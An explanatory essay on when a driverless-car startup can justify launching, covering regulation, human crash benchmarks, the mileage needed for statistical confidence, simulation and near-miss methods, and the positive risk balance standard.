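# Whether a self-driving startup should launch before it has confident evidence of safety

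## What a company decides when it puts driverless cars on the road

A driverless car drives itself on public roads, with no human on board who can take over. Most are taxis that passengers call from a phone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026, and the Chinese company Baidu runs one in Wuhan and other cities (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Other firms, some of them startups that have never carried a passenger, plan to follow.

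A self-driving company has to decide when its cars are safe enough to operate without a human driver. Human drivers cause many deaths, but they also drive a very long way between fatal crashes, so a company cannot show by test driving alone that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. It can launch early, which means offering driverless rides or selling the system to the public before there is confident evidence that the system meets the company's chosen safety threshold. This exposes passengers and everyone else on the road to a risk of unknown size. Or it can wait, but human drivers will keep crashing in the meantime and the company may run out of money.

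### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

People use "self-driving" for two different products. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible and must supervise. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, and nobody has to watch the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety, uses the slogans "You Drive, You Monitor" for driver assistance and "System Drives, You Ride" for cars that need no driver. The agency avoids the word "self-driving" because it describes what a car is doing at the moment, not necessarily what it can do.

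The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes the scale engineers use to classify driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 car needs no human in the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. Nobody sells a Level 5 car. The argument over early launch is mostly about driverless taxis, which are Level 4.

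The distinction affects evidence as well as responsibility. With driver assistance, a human catches many of the software's mistakes, so the crash record reflects the performance of both. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that studies of driver assistance measure how much safer it makes human drivers, whereas a study of an automated driving system has to cover every kind of crash. A company with a huge number of supervised miles may therefore know rather little about how safely its software would drive alone.

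A Level 4 system also has an operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. One company might start on wide suburban streets in dry weather, and another in a dense city centre at night. Since the company chooses the domain, it partly controls how hard the driving will be. Any claim that the cars are safe applies only to the domain the evidence comes from.

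### The steps of a launch

A company usually starts by testing on public roads with a safety driver, who is paid to watch and take over when the system errs. It then removes the safety driver and runs the cars empty or with employees inside. Next it offers free rides to the public, then charges fares, and then expands to more cars, more streets, higher speeds and new cities.

California law requires part of this sequence. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply to run a commercial service, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Where the law is looser, a company can combine or skip steps.

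Launching involves several decisions, and different people bear the risk of each. While a safety driver is on board, safety depends on that person's attention as much as on the software. Removing the safety driver is probably the largest single increase in risk, although opening to the public gets more notice. The car carries no passengers at that stage, so the people newly exposed are pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other cars, none of whom agreed to take part. Free rides add volunteers, who at least know they are trying something new. Paid service adds customers who may just want to get home, and it usually adds a lot of miles.

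According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), 38% of those who died on US roads that year were motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists or others outside an enclosed vehicle. That figure excludes people killed in their own cars when another vehicle hit them.

Expanding a driverless service can change the kind of driving it does. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of one such service in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, they drove more in denser districts, and the expected human crash rate for their mix of streets was more than 30% above the county average. A good record from the testing period would have come from easier driving than the service did later.

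The company also decides separately how many cars to launch. A thousand cars cause a hundred times the expected harm of ten cars with the same crash rate. They also run the same software, so a fault in one is likely a fault in all.

### How often human drivers crash

Safety researchers usually express crash risk as events per mile. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* put US road deaths that year at 39,345 over about 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues use these figures, but NHTSA has since revised them to 39,254 deaths and 1.19 per 100 million miles. Either way, Americans drive roughly 84 million miles for each death.

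Crashes injured about 2.42 million people in 2024, or 74 per 100 million miles driven. That is about 62 people injured for every person killed.

A company that compares its fleet with such figures will count every crash that one of its cars is in, whoever caused it. It therefore has to compare that count with the number of human-driven *vehicles* in crashes, which is higher than the number of crashes because many involve two or more vehicles. The first two columns below come from the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that lists NHTSA's estimates of both. The last column is for a hypothetical startup with 100 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year, 5 million miles in all, and crash exactly as often as the average US vehicle.

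| Police-reported crashes, US, 2024 | Crashes | Vehicles involved | Miles driven per vehicle involved | Expected for the startup in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 55,620 | 59 million | 0.08 |
| Injury, not fatal | 1,676,700 | 3,074,500 | 1.1 million | 4.7 |
| Property damage only | 4,467,000 | 7,815,000 | 420,000 | 12 |

The startup should expect about 17 police-reported crashes in the year, around five of them with injuries, and a fatal crash about once in twelve years. Even if its cars were five times as likely as the average vehicle to be in a fatal crash, they would have about two chances in three of getting through the year without one. A first year with no deaths therefore provides almost no evidence about the risk of death, but the injury and property-damage counts start to be informative quite soon.

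The national average is also a crude standard. A company needs a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers adjusted for place, road type and reporting. Death rates vary widely by state. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles for Massachusetts and 1.59 for New Mexico. The benchmark also changes over time. The national rate fell from 1.38 in 2021 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, so a system that matched the drivers of 2021 would have a death rate about 25% higher than that of drivers in 2025. The rate was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

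The least obvious adjustment is for differences in reporting. The National Safety Council estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, while police records contain 6.2 million. Human drivers often settle minor collisions between themselves, but a driverless car's sensors record them, and federal rules require the company to report many crashes. Comparing all of a fleet's collisions, however minor, with police records would make the fleet look worse than it is.

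### Who may stop a launch in the United States

The federal agency NHTSA regulates vehicle design and performance, while states regulate drivers and vehicle operation. An automated driving system fits this division badly because it is part of the vehicle but also does the driving.

The federal government does not require driverless cars to pass a driving test. Companies test their own vehicles and certify that they meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, airbags and mirrors. Regulators wrote many of those standards with a human driver in mind. A company that installs its system in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can generally comply without proving to federal officials that the system drives well. The Congressional Research Service reports that most Level 4 deployments have kept the conventional controls. A company that wants to remove them can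 ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

NHTSA has stronger powers once the cars are on the road. It collects crash reports, opens investigations and can require a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. Its investigations generally take between 4 and 18 months, which is a long time for a young company.

State rules vary widely. Some states require a permit, and California's DMV can refuse one, revoke it, or limit a fleet's size, area and speed. California requires a company to complete at least 100,000 test miles in total before it starts a driverless commercial service with light vehicles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The average US vehicle travels about three times that distance between police-reported crashes of any kind, so regulators can't be relying on the miles alone. California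 also asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

The states' share of this power is in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would set federal safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles. In July the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would take precedence over state law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a federal law on passenger vehicles as unlikely in the current session. For now, a startup in a state without a permit system largely decides for itself whether to launch.

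### What the company knows about its own cars

Much of the argument about early launch is confused because people have different situations in mind. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a RAND commentary by the researcher Nidhi Kalra, distinguishes several of them.

If a company launches cars it knows are worse than human drivers, there will be more crashes, at least initially. Kalra points out that launching would still give people their travel time back, and might lower total deaths over the years if early use made the cars improve faster. But public anger after a crash could shut the industry down.

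If the company knows its cars are about as safe as human drivers, launching them leaves the number of deaths roughly unchanged. The decision then depends on other benefits, such as mobility for people who cannot drive, and on whether different people die than before.

The decision to launch is easiest for a company that knows its cars are safer than human drivers, though safer cars can still kill people, as airbags have. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 American lives between 1975 and 2017, and that airbags going off killed 320 people up to the start of 2009. How much safer the cars should be is also debatable, since a company that only has to match the average driver has little reason to improve them further.

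The dispute over early launch concerns a company that does not know whether its cars drive more safely than humans, less safely or about as safely. That uncertainty is different from knowing that the cars are average. If they might be twice as safe or twice as dangerous, the sensible choice depends on how likely each possibility is, how many miles the cars will drive before the company finds out, and whether it would stop if they turned out to be more dangerous.

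People on both sides tend to argue as if they knew whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Those who say that every month of delay means more deaths, because human drivers kill 39,000 people a year, assume the cars are safer, while those who say the company is testing inferior machines on the public assume they are more dangerous. Simulation, test tracks and miles with a safety driver all reduce the uncertainty. But Scanlon and colleagues say that any new safety technology starts without a road record, so the first judgement has to rest on testing.

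### Why a startup is in a harder position

An established company may resolve this uncertainty fairly quickly, because a large fleet accumulates miles fast. Kalra calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the distance required for statistical proof about deaths, while 10,000 cars would need about six weeks. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that very few companies had driven enough for statistical testing, and only one had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

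The Congressional Research Service notes that frequent software updates also make a record of past miles less reliable, because the new version may perform differently. A young company is likely to update its software often, and it should if it is finding faults.

Money limits how long a company can keep testing. A startup pays for cars, engineers and safety drivers during the early steps but earns fares only near the end, so it may have to close if it waits for confident evidence of safety. Alphabet could fund Waymo for many years before it earned fares. The company with the least evidence is therefore often under the most pressure to launch.

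A startup cannot rely on Waymo's record either, because that record covers one automated driving system in its own operating domain. A newcomer with different sensors, software and streets may do much better or much worse. Liu and colleagues find that no systematic programme of independent testing exists for such cars, so in many cases the people who judge whether a startup's evidence is good enough will be the people whose company depends on the answer.

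## What would count as confident evidence before launch

The most direct evidence that driverless cars are safe is a very long distance driven with nobody killed. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long that distance has to be, using a few lines of algebra. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, is the best-known work on the question.

### How many miles without a death

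Suppose a fleet has the same small probability F of causing a death in every mile it drives. The chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F. If what happens in one mile doesn't affect the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is R^n.

Now suppose the company has driven n miles and nobody has died. If R^n is 5%, a fleet as dangerous as F would have produced such a clean record only one time in twenty. Statisticians then say that the company has 95% confidence that its true death rate is no higher than F. As a formula, the confidence level C is

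C = 1 − R^n

and solving for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Kalra and Paddock used the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so R is 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.00 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing one by the other gives 275 million miles.

For 95% confidence, the number of miles the company needs is roughly three divided by the human rate. That is about 252 million miles at the 2024 rate of 1.19, and about 294 million at the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, so the test gets longer as human drivers get safer. The hypothetical startup, whose 100 cars drive 5 million miles a year, would need 55 years to cover 275 million miles.

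The choice of 95% confidence is a convention. The required distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence and rises to 422 million at 99%. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has malfunctioned, sets no required confidence level, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). A startup that claims to have "confident" evidence should therefore state its confidence level.

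In a safety test with 95% confidence, a fleet worse than the benchmark would fail at least 95% of the time. This does not mean a fleet that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

Even excellent cars could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one five times as safe has a 55% chance.

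### Two ways to be wrong about launching

If a company launches because of a false positive, meaning that its data wrongly suggest its cars are safer than human drivers, people die who would otherwise have lived. A false negative, where the data fail to show a real improvement, also leads to deaths if the company delays its launch, because human drivers kill people whom the cars would have spared.

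The confidence level limits only false positives. To limit false negatives, a company needs enough statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect a real improvement of a given size.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a company would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. For a 95% confidence interval, it would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. No company could drive that far before launch, because it would take a very large service that was already running.

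The other calculation is closer to the launch decision. Suppose the cars kill 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers. To show this with 95% confidence, the company needs about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 54 people and the cars about 43. But 43 deaths is only just low enough to be significantly different from 54, and chance will push the actual number higher about half the time. The test therefore has only 50% power, meaning a 50% chance of detecting that the cars are safer. Raising the power to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles. If the cars are only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion.

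Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that such calculations rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Kalra and Paddock say the approximation is for cases with more than about 30 expected failures. Their 5 billion miles meets this condition, with 43 expected deaths, but the formula is unreliable for much safer cars. For a fleet that kills 80% fewer people than human drivers, it gives about 177 million miles at 80% power. This is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles under the zero-failure formula, which doesn't use the normal distribution.

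Young used an exact method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The required distance was "only in the millions" of miles for fleets in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers have so few fatal crashes that they are hard to beat. The lower totals are probably due more to Young's goal than to the mathematics. Young was testing for "Vision Zero", a fleet with almost no fatal crashes, and detecting an improvement that large takes far fewer miles than detecting one of 20%. The criticism is correct, but it doesn't help a startup much, because "in the millions" can still mean hundreds of millions of miles.

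### What injuries and crashes show sooner

Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for injuries is 77 reported per 100 million miles, about 70 times their death rate, so the startup can gather evidence about injuries about 70 times as fast. By the same formula, it would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to be 95% confident that its injury rate is no higher than the benchmark, which would take a little over nine months. For police-reported crashes, where the benchmark is 190 per 100 million miles, it would need 1.6 million miles without a crash.

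A company might well announce that it has driven a million miles without a crash, injury or death. The table shows what that record would establish, based on Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Chance that a fleet no better than human drivers has none in a million miles | Highest rate that a clean million miles leaves open, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
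| Death | 1.09 | 99% | 275 times the human rate |
| Reported injury | 77 | 46% | 3.9 times |
| Reported crash | 190 | 15% | 1.6 times |

The million miles would be decent evidence that the cars don't crash much more often than people do. They would not show that the cars injure fewer people, since ordinary human driving would produce the same record almost half the time. They would provide practically no evidence about deaths. The crash figure somewhat overstates the miles needed, because the fairer benchmark counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, which cuts the requirement by slightly less than half.

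The reliability engineer Peter Bishop (2016) thought that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, which he posted to an engineers' mailing list in reply to the RAND report, he pointed out that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. By this reasoning, a fleet of 100 cars could gather the evidence in a year if each drove 10,000 miles.

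The argument depends on driverless cars having the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers, which they may not. A system could avoid nearly all the low-speed bumps that human drivers have and still, very occasionally, fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. A car's seat belts and airbags also don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. A low crash rate makes a low death rate more likely, but a startup should not estimate its death rate from its crash rate using figures for human drivers.

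Paddock was more pessimistic than Bishop. The trade publication Automotive Fleet quoted her as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is true of deaths but too strong for injuries, because a fleet with only two injuries in 10 million miles would have beaten the human benchmark with 95% confidence.

A real fleet will be in some injury crashes, including ones it did not cause. The startup needs 3.9 million miles if it has no such crashes, 6.2 million if it has one, and 8.2 million if it has two. If its cars injure people at half the human rate, it needs about 25 million miles for an 80% chance of proving that they are safer than human drivers. Driving that far would take it five years. A young company can therefore get confident evidence about injuries only if its cars are far safer than human drivers or its fleet grows.

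The company also has to choose a rule for when to stop the test before it sees the data. If it plans a 3.9-million-mile test, has an injury and keeps driving until the numbers look good, it gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this raises the rate of false positives above the stated 5%. Sequential tests allow continuous checking, but they also need a stopping rule chosen in advance.

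### How far earlier evidence can reduce the miles

A company has some evidence of safety before test driving starts, since it knows how it designed the cars and what checks they have passed. Civil aviation faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the amount of affordable test operation was small compared with what was needed to demonstrate the required level of safety. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that in such cases, substantial confidence has to come partly from sources other than observed safe operation.

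A company can use Bayesian statistics to count such evidence. Before the test, it states how likely it thinks a claim is to be true (the prior), and then it updates that probability with the results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a cautious version of this method to Kalra and Paddock's example. In it, a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers and has some confidence that it has succeeded. If it has failed, the method assumes that the cars are only just more dangerous than human drivers, because that is the case a clean record is worst at ruling out.

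To be 95% sure that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the company needs odds of 19 to 1. If it starts out 90% sure that it has met its goal, its odds are already 9 to 1, and the test has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If it starts out 10% sure, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death, far more than the 275 million in the RAND calculation.

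The result depends heavily on the prior. A company that begins 95% sure needs no test miles. For one that begins 90% sure, a year of the startup's driving without a death would raise its confidence to about 90.5%. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from what the company believed at the start, so an outsider should examine the grounds for that belief much more closely than the mileage.

Strong prior confidence also increases the number of miles needed if somebody dies. A fleet 100 times safer than human drivers would hardly ever kill anyone, so a single death strongly suggests that the company had not met its goal. After one death, the cautious method with a 90% prior needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that treats all death rates as equally likely.

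Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could justify a strong prior. If the system is simple and uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A strong prior is harder to justify for the main driving software. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that rigorous engineering traditionally gave a strong prior, which testing then confirmed or refuted. Machine learning weakens that prior because engineers can't readily inspect how the software reaches its output. Public roads weaken it further because no developer can foresee every situation on them.

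Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning expert knowledge or experience with earlier systems into a prior. Until one exists, they recommend treating all rates as equally likely, which brings the required test distance back to RAND's figure. This is probably too strict, since it ignores real knowledge. But a startup that chooses its own prior largely determines its own result. If it wants credit for earlier evidence, someone without a stake in the launch should set the prior before the test begins.

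### Simulation and test tracks

Simulation lets a company run dangerous situations thousands of times without endangering anyone. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Those differences can cause false alarms, when the system fails in simulation but would have handled the same situation on the road, or false confidence, when the simulation is easier than real driving and hides a fault.

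False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is worse because the company sees no problem to check. Running more simulations doesn't remove it, since every run contains the same modelling errors. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds that simulators usually randomise each physical condition independently, so they under-represent dangerous combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility.

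A crash rate is also hard to estimate from simulated tests. If engineers choose scenarios because they are difficult, the share that end in a crash is a poor measure of how often the car would crash on an ordinary trip. To estimate the rate, a company has to know how common each scenario is on real roads.

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan devised a two-part test to try to address this. They used it on Autoware.Universe, open-source software for Level 4 driving.

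The competency test is like a driving licence exam and covers 14 skills, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian. For each skill, the researchers generated dozens of cases at different levels of risk and ran each case three times. A single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14, including traffic lights, cars cutting in and pedestrians at crosswalks. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases.

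The driving test then puts the software in continuous simulated traffic. Crashes are so rare in realistic traffic that nearly all the computing time would go to uneventful driving. The test therefore makes other road users behave dangerously more often than they really do, and corrects for this by giving each such event less weight. If a dangerous lane change is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, a crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

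After about 3,500 laps of the simulated course, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of human drivers. The simulated traffic seems realistic in at least one respect: its human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real Michigan data. The test also exposed a previously unknown bug that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed the bug.

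This is an impressive way to reject software. It detected a terrible crash rate without putting anyone at risk, and no company would need millions of road miles to learn that such a system isn't ready. A pass would be weaker evidence, because the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects and so did not test whether it could detect them with its own sensors. The course also had a 30 mph limit, and the test assumed daylight and fair weather. Commercial software may perform far better than Autoware, so the result is little evidence about the industry.

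Test tracks avoid some of these problems because the car, its sensors and the road are real. They can also reproduce rare events on demand. But a track is much simpler than a city, and staging each scenario takes time and money. Liu and colleagues tested two skills of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, on their track with a dummy car and a dummy child. The car passed all ten cases. They meant this only as a demonstration. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample of dangerous situations, the zero-failure formula would still allow a failure rate of up to 26%.

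### Supervised miles and near misses

A startup may drive millions of miles on real roads before it removes the safety driver. Those miles help it find faults, but as with driver assistance, the crash record reflects the human as well as the software. To get injury data that reflects the software alone, the company has to run the cars without a safety driver for millions of miles, which puts everyone else on the road at risk before the service opens to the public.

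Companies often count disengagements instead, which are the times when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate doesn't measure safety. Safety drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the software improves, they may also trust it too much and pay less attention. A company that treats the rate as a target has a dangerous incentive to discourage its drivers from intervening.

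A company can reconstruct each takeover in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed without it. This turns some takeovers into useful evidence, but the result depends on the simulated behaviour of everyone else at the scene.

Near misses are another way to learn from events more common than crashes. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Li and colleagues point out that many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to spare end safely, so such measures are good for ranking encounters by severity but unreliable for estimating the absolute risk of a crash.

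Extreme value theory lets an analyst estimate crash risk by fitting a curve to the closest encounters and extending it to zero seconds, where a crash happens. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others in which this method, applied to human driving, gave results consistent with crash statistics while using far less driving than a standard test needs. Researchers have also used data from autonomous vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026).

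A startup could do this early, since its cars record every encounter. The weak point is extending the curve beyond the data, because the estimate depends on how closeness is measured and the curve's assumed shape is hard to check there. The method also assumes that crashes are like near misses, only closer. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian might go straight from normal driving to a fatal collision, a risk that even a thousand well-handled close calls would not reveal.

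Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, including simulation, scenario tests, Bayesian priors and extreme value theory. They concluded that none can fully replace test driving.

### Updates and new cities

All the mileage calculations assume that the cars' risk stays constant, but a software update or a new operating domain breaks that assumption. If the startup updates its software every month, each version covers only about 420,000 miles, which is too little for confidence even about police-reported crashes, let alone injuries.

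In practice the company adds up the miles of many versions and argues that each is at least as safe as the last. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles it needs if it is unsure of that argument. The company that began 90% sure of its goal and drove 69 million miles without a death can be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it then releases a new version or moves to a new city, it needs no further miles if it is certain that the risk is no higher than before. It needs another 19 million if it is 99% sure, and 170 million, more than double the original test, if it is 80% sure. It needs more miles because the old ones showed only that the old version was safe on the old roads, not whether the risk is higher now.

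To avoid starting again, companies can replay recorded sensor data through the new software and check that it still handles old problems. Betschinske and colleagues note that this works less well after a hardware change, because even moving a sensor can alter what the car detects. Recorded traffic also can't react to the car, so if the new version brakes where the old one didn't, the traffic carries on as before. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which claims an update affects and retesting those, instead of keeping or discarding all the old evidence.

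Even an update meant to fix a known fault needs its own evidence. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. All the affected cars had received the new software by the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating similar incidents with school buses in Austin, including two from January 2026, after the recall.

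## Safer than the average human driver

Many people think a company may launch once its cars are safer than the average human driver. Engineers call this threshold positive risk balance. Automated driving meets it if it causes no more harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

### The German commission's rule

The term goes back to a report by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The transport minister appointed its 14 members, who included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. According to the second of their 20 rules, licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless it "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This is slightly stricter than requiring no more harm than human drivers cause, since a system that only matched them would fail. Under the third rule,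 risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road if the overall balance of risks is positive.

The rule makes a positive balance necessary to justify licensing, but not sufficient, and it begins by putting the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. Some summaries lost this distinction. The research centre iMOVE listed as a key finding that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission's sixth rule is more cautious, stating that introducing such systems "may be" ethically required if doing so can reduce harm.

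Parts of German law are worded more strictly than the commission's threshold. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that several paragraphs of the country's implementing regulation demand hazard-free operation. Taken literally, this requirement would ban self-driving cars, because no vehicle is free of risk.

### The case for the threshold

Suppose driverless cars take over M miles from human drivers who cause h deaths per mile, and the cars cause a deaths per mile. The number of deaths changes by M × (a − h), so it falls if a is even slightly below h. At the 2024 US rate, human drivers cause about 12 deaths per billion miles, and cars that were 10% safer would cause about 11. On this argument, the cars don't have to be nearly perfect, and a death is equally bad whether a person or a machine was driving.

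The case for this standard assumes that the cars replace miles somebody would have driven anyway. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that cheap driverless rides could add traffic or draw passengers from public transport, which is safer. If the cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 20% farther by car, deaths rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per head of population. The extra trips have value to the people who take them, but that value isn't a safety benefit.

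### Which human driver

The average human driver's crash rate is total crashes divided by total miles driven, so it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or 17 years old, and people in old cars without automatic braking. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cautions that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

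Drivers differ a lot in how safe they are. The Open Road Law Blog cites 2017 figures of 26.3 road deaths per 100,000 men aged 20 to 24 and 6.2 per 100,000 women aged 60 to 64. These rates are per person, so they partly reflect how much each group travels, but they show why somebody has to choose which drivers to compare a self-driving car with.

One alternative to the average driver is a "model driver" who is always sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Scanlon and colleagues describe work by Goodall, who used studies of everyday driving to estimate such a driver's crash rate.

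A human in a modern car is another possible benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars have roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so a system that beat the average driver by only 10% would be more dangerous than an ordinary person in a new car.

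To find out whether total harm falls, a company should compare its cars with the drivers they replace, including drunk ones, because those drivers' crashes would stop. A driverless taxi may replace a passenger who would have driven home from a bar, or a sober professional driver. If it mostly replaces professional drivers, comparing it with the average driver may exaggerate the benefit. A startup could estimate roughly which is more common by asking passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

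### What counts as safer

People usually express positive risk balance in terms of deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage.

Crash counts are a poor guide to deaths if a driverless fleet has a different mix of crashes from human drivers, and the evidence suggests that it does. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, about a fifth to a half of their share among human drivers.

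Injury counts have a different problem because driverless cars are often empty. Among crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which is a real benefit, but it also isn't transporting anyone. If a taxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, its harm per mile has to be less than half that of a private car for the whole trip to be safer.

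Some companies prefer to count only the crashes their cars caused. Koopman objects that a death counts whoever was to blame, and that a car that was 49% responsible for a crash was still partly to blame. Positive risk balance concerns total harm, so it has to include every crash. Counting only the crashes a car caused could also hide bad driving. If a car often brakes for no reason and other drivers hit it from behind, those drivers will usually get the blame.

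### How researchers build a human benchmark

The human crash rate usually comes from police records. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) built benchmarks for the United States and three counties from 2022 data. They all work for Waymo, which benefits if human drivers look worse, but they used public data and others can repeat the calculation.

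The benchmark for human drivers started at 3.29 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, based on 10.5 million vehicles and 3.2 trillion miles. Leaving out trucks and motorcycles raised the rate to 3.43. Also leaving out freeway crashes and miles raised it to 4.10, 25% above the initial rate. Freeways were excluded because driverless taxis at the time carried passengers only on surface streets.

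The researchers next correct for crashes that police never hear about. By one estimate, police hear about 40% of crashes that cause only property damage and 68% of crashes with non-fatal injuries. The researchers divide the police counts by those shares, which multiplies the damage-only count by 2.5 and the non-fatal injury count by about 1.5. This raises the benchmark for injury crashes from 1.21 to 1.76 vehicles per million miles. They do not adjust the count of fatal crashes, because they assume police hear about all of them.

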